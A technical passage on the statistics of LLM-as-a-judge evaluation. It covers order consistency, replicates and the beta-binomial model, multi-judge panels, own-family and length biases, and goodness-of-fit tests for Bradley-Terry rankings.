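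Brocai and Becker tested six models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on 200 graded student essays. Each model judged every pair in both orders. They then checked which measures of consistency were associated with rankings that agreed with the human ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 |
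| Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Same verdict in both orders, most different quarter | 0.90 |
| Share of intransitive triples | −0.61 |

Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on 22% of the pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Their rankings were about equally accurate, correlating at 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ratings. None of the six models produced full cycles. All their intransitive triples involved ties, and most had the pattern that a criterion produces, with two ties and one winner.

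These figures rest on 12 data points, from six models, each tested on two sets of texts. Only the correlation for very different pairs was statistically significant, but −0.61 is sizeable, and a larger study might well confirm that intransitivity predicts poor rankings. The best measure also requires knowing which pairs are very different, which usually means already having human ratings.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, view consistency more favourably. Across 13 models, their measures of order consistency and transitivity correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers. A likely reason for the difference is that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency may therefore help distinguish strong judges from weak ones, but be less useful for choosing between judges of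 similar ability.

Close pairs also matter more in training than in Brocai and Becker's rankings. Feng and colleagues found about three times as much inconsistency when all responses came from one model as when they came from six models of different ability. Developers who collect preference labels often compare responses from a single model, so they can't rely on pairs of very different responses to offset errors on close pairs.

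A judge can apply the same bias every time and still pass every consistency check in this section. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer text, regardless of content, ranks any set of texts by length. If no two texts are equally long, it has no circular triads and a ζ of 1, gives the same verdict when the order of the texts changes, and produces the same ranking in every run.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may be a partial example. In Xu and colleagues' study, the order of the responses affected at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Yet without the band for near-ties, it had about as few hard cases as GPT-4 Turbo. Xu and colleagues suspect that after averaging removed most of the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided its verdicts and made them transitive.

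## Repeated judgments and panels of judges

Ten people who each judge a pair of foods ten times produce as many judgments as a hundred people who each judge it once, but they provide less information about consumers in general. Sensory scientists therefore count assessors separately from replicates, which are repeated judgments of the same pair by the same assessor.

Repeated judgments can also show whether a 50:50 result comes from indifferent people or from two groups with opposite tastes, which one forced choice per person cannot. If each person judges the pair ten times, indifferent people choose product A about five times, while people with strong tastes choose it nearly always or hardly ever. A company could sell whichever recipe is cheaper if people are indifferent, but might want to sell both if tastes are split.

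Repeating a comparison even once helps estimate how many people have a real preference. Moody, a market researcher, gives an example in which 250 people compared two versions of an oatmeal twice. 97 chose A both times, 73 chose B both times and 80 switched. Someone who can't tell the versions apart should switch half the time, so the 80 switchers suggest that about 160 people couldn't tell them apart. That leaves 90 people with a real preference, 57 for A and 33 for B. Moody thinks some people may have switched deliberately to be fair to both versions, which would make the estimate of 160 too high.

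Moody recommends dropping the switchers. In the example, A leads by 1.5 standard errors after the first tasting, and by 1.8 after the second if the analyst drops the switchers. Keeping them and splitting each one's vote between A and B also gives 1.8, because a switcher adds nothing to A's lead or to its standard error. The improvement therefore comes from the second tasting. Counting all 500 judgments as independent would give 2.1, which is too high because each person's second answer partly repeats the first.

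### The beta-binomial correction

In *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, Linander (2018) names the beta-binomial model as one of two widely used ways to handle replicates, citing a 1998 paper by Ennis and Bi. In this model, each assessor has their own probability of choosing A. These probabilities have a mean of μ across assessors, and γ is the correlation between two judgments by the same assessor. The correlation is 0 if all assessors have the same probability and 1 if they always repeat their first choice. A positive γ produces extra variation, which statisticians call overdispersion.

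For N assessors with n replicates each, the variance of A's overall share is

μ(1 − μ)/(Nn) × [1 + (n − 1)γ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent judgments. Dividing the number of judgments by the part in brackets therefore gives the number of independent judgments that the data are worth. For ten assessors with ten replicates each and a γ of 0.5, that is

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18

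If A wins 62 of the 100 comparisons, an analyst who ignores the correlation gets a standard error of 5 percentage points and concludes that consumers prefer A. The corrected standard error is 11.7 points, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. Further replicates hardly help, because ten assessors can't provide more information than 20 independent judgments would, however many times they taste.

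With one judgment per person, n − 1 is zero and γ drops out of the formula, so single judgments can't distinguish indifference from opposite tastes. With repeated judgments, the analyst can estimate γ from how much the assessors' totals vary. For a 50:50 result, a γ near zero suggests indifference. A γ of 0.5 would mean that about 41% of people choose their preferred product at least 90% of the time.

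R Documentation's *betabin* describes a test of whether γ is above zero and warns that the test's p-values are probably slightly too large. Analysts often use a chance-corrected version of the model for difference tests. *Analyzing data using the chance-corrected beta-binomial model* (2019) gives confidence intervals for both the average success rate and the differences between assessors.

Ignoring individual differences can also hide a real effect. Linander simulated 25 assessors who each compared eight products with a control, twice. When the assessors varied widely in their general tendency to choose the test product, a model that ignored this variation detected small differences between products 12% of the time, while a model with a term for each assessor detected them 57% of the time. Every assessor judged every product, so the second model could separate each person's general tendency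 from the differences between products.

### Repeated calls to one judge

Repeated calls to one LLM judge are like replicates from a single assessor, so a majority vote reduces the noise in the verdicts but not the judge's bias. Repetition can therefore make a label worse. If a judge has a 40% chance of picking the better response because that response is shorter, the majority of 11 independent calls picks it 25% of the time.

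*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. Most pairs were far more stable, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs. The paper concludes that about one verdict in seven would change in a second run, but this underestimates the rate. If 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair are in the minority, two runs disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of the time.

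The experiment also randomised the order of the responses between runs, so the 13.6% combines random variation with order effects. At temperature 0 the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the default temperature, a majority of 11 votes matched the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average, but the 50-vote majority is only the judge's usual verdict and may be wrong. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating a single wording would not have revealed.

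Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 with fixed model versions. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, this noise mostly averaged out, and the same models ranked at the top in all ten runs. Two Claude Sonnet judges were noisier, and their top three or top five differed in about half of all comparisons between runs. Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Of 15 expected orderings between models, 12 held in every Gemini run, but only eight held for every judge.

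Cached replies can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the replicates were initially identical because the service connecting the researcher to the models was returning stored replies. Developers need to turn off caching before measuring a judge's noise.

The beta-binomial model can also predict how much repeated votes improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) applies it to votes grouped by pair instead of by person, so the correlation measures how consistently a judge is right or wrong on the same pair. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3%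 with one vote to 48.2% with five. The model's predictions were always within two percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find biases that repetition can't reveal, developers compare a judge's verdicts with human labels. Some agreement will be luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

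κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the people chose independently but still gave each answer as often as they do now. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges, and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains less than half of the gap between those two figures, because with two equally common answers it would be 50%, and 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, but κ apparently includes them. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, a κ of 0.48 would mean about 65% raw agreement. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, Claude Opus 4.6 has 94.3%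 agreement and a κ of 0.88, almost exactly the value expected with 50% chance agreement.

Raw agreement can also rise because judges give less varied answers. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges evaluated how AI agents used software tools. They agreed with each other on 79.1% of verdicts when the prompt included the correct answer (κ = 0.42), and on 92.6% when it didn't (κ = 0.56). The paper attributes the higher agreement to the prompt without the answer narrowing the range of verdicts, not to genuine consensus.

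A judge's measured agreement also depends on which human labels it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Developers should therefore compare a judge's κ with how well people agree among themselves. In Yang and colleagues' study, the best judge's κ was 0.75 on one set of pairs, below the 0.92 between people, and 0.62 on a set of technical answers, above the 0.56 between people.

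### Nine judges, two votes

A panel of different models seems a natural remedy for one judge's bias, but it works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for replicates applies here too, with judges in place of tastings:

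9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges were therefore worth about two independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was correct on 72.0% of items, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been correct on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge was correct on 71.8% of items, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

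However, a developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel did better than a judge chosen at random. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result. Its three judges agreed with the human consensus at κ values of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote reached 0.74.

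Debatable labels may have caused some of the shared errors, since Kohli deliberately included items that divided people, but human disagreement explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. The panel was also equivalent to just two votes on preference pairs from RewardBench.

### Judges and their own families

A judge can also favour particular candidates. Awuni and colleagues measured whether their four judges favoured responses from their own model family, although no judge evaluated its own responses. The obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had almost none. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's responses highest and Yi's lowest, so the method confuses quality with favouritism. The researchers instead held the responses fixed and compared the judges:

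| Family of the responses | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy for Llama.) Familiar phrasing may partly explain the effect. Text from a judge's own family was easier for the judge to predict, and including this predictability in the analysis reduced the effect by 61%.

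Repeating calls or swapping the order doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own model family. A panel with an equal number of judges from each candidate's family can balance this preference, but an uneven panel may not. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

### Checking one judge with another

Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this check in a preregistered study. Five judges re-evaluated 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine chatbots, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. The Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking of the chatbots and the ranking from human votes was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for both Claude Opus 5.5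 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

The human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of chatbots. The table shows how often the three cheaper judges also reached a statistically clear conclusion on these pairs, and how often their conclusions matched the human ones.

| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions | Matched the human votes |
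|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

A second judge helped only by filtering out Luna's errors, and this left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same mistake, so checking one against the other didn't help. Without human votes, a developer couldn't tell which case applied.

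When all three judges picked a winner, they all contradicted the human vote in 15.8% of comparisons. That figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements with the vote had been independent. However, each comparison had only one voter, and an unusual vote would make every good judge appear wrong at once.

### More prompts or more judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* examines whether a developer can make up for having only one judge by adding prompts. It divides the error in a chatbot's average score into several parts, of which two matter most here:

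error variance ≈ σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j

The first term covers chatbots doing better on some prompts than others, and shrinks as the number of prompts n_i grows. The second covers judges favouring different chatbots, as with family preference, and shrinks only as the number of judges n_j grows. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, reliability (the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between chatbots) cannot exceed

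σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the variance between chatbots. When judges scored MT-Bench answers separately, this limit was 0.60 for a group of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for the six current models among them. With 30 prompts, a reliability of 0.8 required 25 judges like the nine.

When judges score responses separately, more prompts can't replace more judges. In paired comparisons, however, the reliability limit rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share. The limit also depends on which judges and chatbots the developer includes, which may be why Han and Kim's pairwise rankings varied so much between judges.

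### Giving each judge its own weight

A majority vote counts a discerning judge and a careless one equally. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, instead extend the Bradley-Terry model with a discrimination parameter σ_k for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)

All the judges share the same scores s. The parameter σ_k is the inverse of the slope in Liu and colleagues' model, so a judge with a lower σ_k prefers the higher-scoring response more consistently. If two responses' scores differ by 1, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ_k of 2 does so 62% of the time. When the program fits the scores, it weights each judge by 1/σ_k, so the first judge counts four times as much as the second.

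Qian and colleagues estimate the scores and the σ_k values together, without human labels, from the probabilities that each judge assigns to the two answers, averaged over both presentation orders. The resulting rankings were closer to human ratings than those from simple averaging, and judges with lower σ_k values tended to produce fewer circular triads.

The model assumes one correct ranking and estimates it from the judges' own choices. If four of five judges favour long answers, the fitted scores will be higher for long answers, and a fifth judge that ignores length will get a high σ_k and little influence. σ_k therefore measures how clearly a judge's choices support the panel's common ranking, which may be inaccurate.

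### Screening and dropping judges

Sensory laboratories can screen candidates for a trained panel with pairs that have a known difference. If the pass mark is 15 correct answers out of 20 pairs, someone who guesses has only a 2% chance of passing. But the test also rejects 34% of candidates with a δ of 1, who are reasonably able and judge 76% of pairs correctly. With 200 pairs and a pass mark of 126, both kinds of mistake would be very rare, and a test of that length is practical for an LLM judge.

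Laboratories also monitor panellists after selecting them. Linander estimates a separate d′ for each of 25 assessors on eight attributes, such as stickiness and silkiness, and plots the results to show which assessors respond alike and which differ from the rest. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a similar sequence for LLM judges. The developer first checks whether typos, line breaks and synonyms in the prompt affect the judge's measurements, and compares the judge with people only if it passes this check.

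Awuni and colleagues set their exclusion rules before calculating any family preference, so they could not choose judges to suit the result. They excluded Falcon 40B, which gave a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, compared with an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. They also excluded one of their three human annotators under rules set in advance.

Dropping a dissenting judge removes error when other evidence shows that the judge is unreliable. For example, it may fail pairs with known answers, change its verdict between replicates, or follow the order of the responses. Disagreement alone is weaker evidence. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for judging, agreed with the six main judges at close to chance level (κ of 0.01 to 0.07). This is a good reason to test Prometheus-2 against an answer key, but it doesn't prove that Prometheus-2 is wrong, because the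 six judges could share a bias.

For questions of preference, whether a dissenting judge is wrong depends on whose preferences the developer wants to predict. GPT-6 Luna predicts Chatbot Arena voters' preferences poorly, but it might predict another group's better.

Suppose 70% of users prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and a panel of ten judges happens to split the same way. Dropping the three dissenters would change the preference label for brief answers from 70% to 100% and remove the minority's preference from the training data. Keeping all ten judges isn't always right either, because a panel of models may not split the way users do, and the developer can learn how users split only from the users themselves.

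## Biases tied to the items, and tests of model fit

In ASTM International's chocolate example, three-digit codes on the cups keep assessors from knowing which recipe they are drinking. This practice, called blind coding, is easy when the cue is separate from the product. For example, a tester can take gum out of its wrapper. Hunt's study suggests that the wrapper matters, since people favoured the first gum less strongly when they saw the brand.

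For an LLM judge, blind coding means removing model names and anything else in the prompt that describes where a response came from. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the effect of leaving such cues in. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, and in most of the experiments the same language model had paraphrased both summaries. The judges saw each pair without labels and then with various source labels, including placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information. With a plain prompt, the net shift in three judges' verdicts was entirely toward the summary that the placebo label favoured.

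This result gives only the direction of the movement, and would be the same whether the labels changed 1% of verdicts or 50%. The paper also has no confidence intervals. In another of its results, one paraphrase carried a language model's label and the other a traditional program's, and all the movement followed the labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, almost none of it did. A judge that trusted labels should follow them in both cases, so part of the movement may have another cause. But a developer can remove the labels without knowing the cause, because removing them has no drawback.

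Blind coding can't remove cues that are part of the response, such as phrasing, length and format. Judges in Awuni and colleagues' study favoured responses from their own model families, perhaps partly because the phrasing was familiar. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one of two summaries, between 4% and 11% of the plain-prompt verdicts shifted toward the padded summary.

### Length and quality in the same equation

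A developer who can't remove length can try to subtract its influence, by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A, shown first, beats B = (s_A − s_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + b

Here x is the length of a response, or 1 for an elaborated response and 0 for a plain one. The coefficient c is the judge's length bias, and b is the order effect. The developer fits the model and ranks the responses by s, which is supposed to be quality with the length bias removed.

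Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work if each response has its own score and a fixed length. (This Xu is not the one who studied preference cycles.) Take any number t, add t·x to every score and subtract t from c. The log-odds become

(s_A + t·x_A) − (s_B + t·x_B) + (c − t)(x_A − x_B) + b
= (s_A − s_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + b

Every predicted outcome is unchanged, so no set of comparisons can favour one value of c over another.

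Suppose a plain answer has a score of 1.0, an elaborated one has a score of 0.6, and c is 0.9. The elaborated answer wins with log-odds of −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5, or 62% of the time. If t is 0.9, the scores become 1.0 and 1.5, c becomes zero, and the elaborated answer still wins 62% of the time. The win rate is therefore the same whether the judge picks a worse answer because it is longer or has no length bias and the longer answer is better. The order effect b doesn't have this problem, because the same response can be shown in either position while its length stays fixed.

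Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on real verdicts from 48 sets of answers. They refitted all the scores for a range of values of c and compared how well the model fitted. A difference in fit of 1 nat means that one value of c makes the data about 2.7 times as likely as another. The difference was 0.0000 nats in every set, and it was still 0.0000 after they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold.

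Statistical software may still report a value for c, because it often includes a mild penalty (or, in Bayesian terms, a prior) that pulls estimates toward zero. The penalty then chooses among all the versions that fit equally well. Xu and colleagues derive what it chooses:

estimated c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here N is the number of responses, φ = s + c·x is a response's apparent quality, and λ and 1/τ² are the strengths of the penalties on the scores and on c. With 30 answers, half of them elaborated, and the paper's usual settings (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the estimate of c is 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between the elaborated and plain answers. The program therefore treats nearly the whole difference as bias, which is correct only if elaborated answers are no better on average.

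### When the assumption holds

Xu and colleagues built a test in which elaboration does not make an answer better. They assembled 30 short accounts of the Moon from true and false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to about half of the accounts. Five accounts in each set contained only true statements, and recall is the share of these five that appear in the judge's top five.

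| Judge | Recall without length term | Recall with length term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The length term raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five weaker judges but did not raise it for the frontier models, which already found all five accounts. Only Llama and Qwen judged enough sets to test for statistical significance, and the result was significant for both. Swapping the order and taking a majority vote did not help the five weaker judges, whose average recall stayed at 0.61, because length bias is the same in either order.

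The assumption can fail on real text. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, people rated longer summaries higher, and the length term reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the length term helped less as the correlation between quality and length grew, and it became harmful somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. That point depended mostly on the size of the judge's bias and the number of responses, so a developer can't use a single correlation as a cut-off.

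The judge's reaction to length also depends on what the extra words look like. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every test pair with equal content but penalised obvious filler, and a word count would not distinguish elaboration from filler.

### The same content at two lengths

Xu and colleagues first apply a standard remedy to this kind of problem, which they acknowledge economists and psychometricians have long known about. They produce a plain and an elaborated version of each piece of content and give both the same score s. When a judge compares the two versions, s cancels and only c and b remain. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes b, leaving only c. The trick with t no longer works, because the two versions share a score and it can't change by a different amount for each.

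The researchers analysed the same verdicts first with a separate score for every version, then with a shared score. In the first analysis, the verdicts carried 0.0000 nats of information about c. In the second, they carried 10.8 nats for 8 pieces of content, 30.8 for 15, 75.3 for 25 and 172.7 for 40.

A food company could do something similar by serving one recipe with and without a tasteless colouring. The method depends on the colouring being tasteless or, for text, on the longer version being no better. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagree about this. Three annotators judged whether edits to scientific claims made them say more than their evidence supported. Pairs of annotators agreed at least 97% of the time on changes of format, tone or clause order, but only 69% on padding and 40% on added detail about things already mentioned.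 Some early padding phrases, such as "as is well known", made claims of their own. A developer who uses two renderings should therefore have people confirm that they are equally good, because otherwise c will include any real difference between them.

### A few trusted labels

The other remedy is to test the assumption on a small set of trusted comparisons, which Xu and colleagues call anchors. The developer uses the length term only if the model agrees with the anchors at least as well with it as without it. The researchers checked this rule with 6,000 random draws of anchors from 60 sets of answers. With five anchors, the rule wrongly applied the correction twice. With ten or more, it never did, but with only 60 sets, the researchers can conclude only that the true rate of this error is probably below 6% of sets.

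The rule is much less reliable when the correction would help. With 40 anchors, it switched the correction on in 59% of the sets where length was irrelevant to quality. Average recall in those sets was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on. At the paper's prices, 40 anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as all the weak judge's comparisons of one set. If the developer can reuse the decision for 100 similar sets, the anchors add about 10% to the cost of the weak judge's comparisons.

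The anchors must not share the bias. Xu and colleagues mention a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, which rewards detail. On that set, the length term lowered agreement with the ranking. A developer relying on anchors from such a judge would leave the length preference uncorrected. Human anchors avoid this problem only if they come from the people whose preferences the developer wants to predict. If those people prefer longer answers, the judge should prefer them too.

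### What other corrections assume

Several evaluations already include terms for length or model family. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model with both terms to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench. They report a length coefficient of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268) and an affinity of 0.411 for models from GPT-4's own family, and treat both as measured biases. Chatbot Arena makes a similar correction, called style control, by adding length and formatting terms to each comparison (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*).

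Xu and colleagues' proof does not rule out these length coefficients, because the scores belong to chatbots and not to single responses. A chatbot's answers vary in length across prompts, so the analyst can test whether it wins more often when it writes more. To call the result a bias, the analyst has to assume that the chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Some outside support for this assumption comes from AlpacaEval, where adjusting for length made the ranking agree much better with human votes.

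The affinity estimate is less reliable. If GPT-4 is the only judge, each chatbot either always belongs to the judge's family or never does. The developer could then raise the score of every GPT model by t and lower the affinity by t without changing the model's predictions. In that case, the estimate of 0.411, for which Katoch and colleagues give no interval, would come from the penalty they used in fitting. They also report that the full correction raised the scores of the affiliated models, although removing favouritism should lower them. Using judges from several families would make the affinity identifiable, because both related and unrelated judges would assess the same response, as in Awuni and colleagues' comparison.

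| Method | What varies | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Length term, one score per response | Nothing | Quality is unrelated to length |
| Length term, one score per chatbot | A chatbot's length from prompt to prompt | Its longer answers are no better than its shorter ones |
| Family term, one judge | Nothing | Related and unrelated chatbots are about equally good |
| Family term, several judges | The judge | Judges from other families are neutral |
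| Two renderings | Length, with the same content | The longer rendering is no better |
| Trusted anchors | The source of the labels | The anchors don't share the bias |

### Residuals by pair

Tests of fit for the Bradley-Terry model won't detect length bias, because the scores absorb the bias completely and the fit stays as good as before. The tests can, however, indicate that a single score per item is too simple to describe the judge's choices. Preference cycles are one sign of this, but the model can also fit badly without any cycles.

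The simplest check compares the observed win rate of each pair with the predicted one:

residual = (observed rate − predicted rate) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the predicted rate and n is the number of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that named a winner, but the two models' results against other opponents imply a rate of 60.3%. The residual is about 8, while 95% of residuals should lie between −2 and 2 if the model is right. Arena votes vary more than independent votes would, with a variance about 1.7 times as large according to Bakshi and colleagues. Allowing for this reduces the residual to about 6, which is still far too large to be chance.

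With hundreds of pairs, a few residuals will be large by accident, so the analyst also needs an overall test. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, provide one for any model in which the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores. This includes both Thurstone's Case V and Bradley-Terry. The analyst splits the comparisons of each pair in half and fits the scores to one half. In the other half, suppose an item wins Z of k comparisons and the fitted win rate is F. The pair contributes

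Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F·Z/k + F²

to the test statistic. If the true win rate is p, the average value of this expression is p² − 2Fp + F² = (p − F)², the squared error of the model. Squaring the difference between Z/k and F directly would add p(1 − p)/k of sampling noise for every pair, so even a correct model would seem to have errors.

The analyst sets a threshold for the total by simulating many datasets from models that satisfy the assumption and taking the value that only 5% of the simulated totals exceed. Makur and Singh applied the test to chatbot comparisons from LMSYS, the organisation that started Chatbot Arena, and repeated it with many random splits of the data. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold with small groups of chatbots, compared with about 60% with 21 chatbots. A group of roughly nine fitted well. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models failed together, so the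 choice of curve did not cause the poor fit.

The larger group may fail partly because the test is more powerful there. If every pair has been compared, the smallest misfit the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items. The test also doesn't identify the cause of a misfit. Makur and Singh kept the two orders of each pair separate, so an order effect alone would count as misfit. The formula requires at least two comparisons of a pair in the second half of the data, so the test can't be used on preference labels with only one judgment per pair. With such labels, the analyst can only pool residuals by type of pair, such as pairs from the same chatbot.

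### Similar models and Luce's axiom

Bakshi and colleagues suspected that the misfit would be concentrated in pairs of similar models because of an old objection to Luce's choice axiom. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The corresponding rule for paired comparisons is that the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C, which is always true of Bradley-Terry scores.

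In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later authors retold with a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the axiom predicts that each option gets a third of the trips, but the car would presumably keep half and the two buses would share the rest. Similarity also matters in paired comparisons. Between two nearly identical recordings, the one with slightly better sound wins easily, even though both do about equally well against a different piece.

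Thurstone's general law allows for this through the correlation r. If both items have the same standard deviation σ, the law becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σ√(2(1 − r))))

Suppose a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one by 0.3σ, and an unrelated chatbot is exactly as good as the old version. If impressions of the new version and the unrelated chatbot are uncorrelated, the new version wins 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the new version also beats the old one 58% of the time. But if impressions of the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, because they share most of their strengths and faults, the new version beats the old one 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the scores, so it can't give both 58% and 75%. Counting circular triads wouldn't reveal the problem, because the better item still wins more than half the time whenever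 two items differ in quality, so no cycle appears.

Bakshi and colleagues added one multiplier to the Bradley-Terry model for each kind of relationship:

log-odds = k(s_A − s_B)

with k set to 1 for unrelated chatbots. In Thurstone's terms, k is √((1 − r₀)/(1 − r)), where r₀ is the correlation between unrelated chatbots. They fitted the model to about 1.1 million Arena votes that named a winner, cast up to August 2024.

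| Relationship | Multiplier k | 95% interval | Implied correlation if r₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 0.47 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.20 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. That dataset was much smaller, so each estimate is uncertain, but together they differ clearly from 1. In the 2025 data, similar wording predicted the effect better than family membership, which added little once the model included wording. In votes from mid-2024, family membership still added some information.

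Voters also declared more ties between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). A criterion τ would also explain this. When two impressions are highly correlated, the felt difference varies less and stays below the criterion more often. For equally good chatbots, a criterion that produces 35% ties when impressions are uncorrelated would produce about 47% ties when their correlation is 0.47. This comparison is rough, because unrelated chatbots also tend to differ more in quality.

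The correction hardly changed the Arena ranking because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version is better than the last. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate between them to within three percentage points. When the estimate came from votes against other chatbots, analysed with plain Bradley-Terry, it stayed about 2.5 points off however many votes the lab collected.

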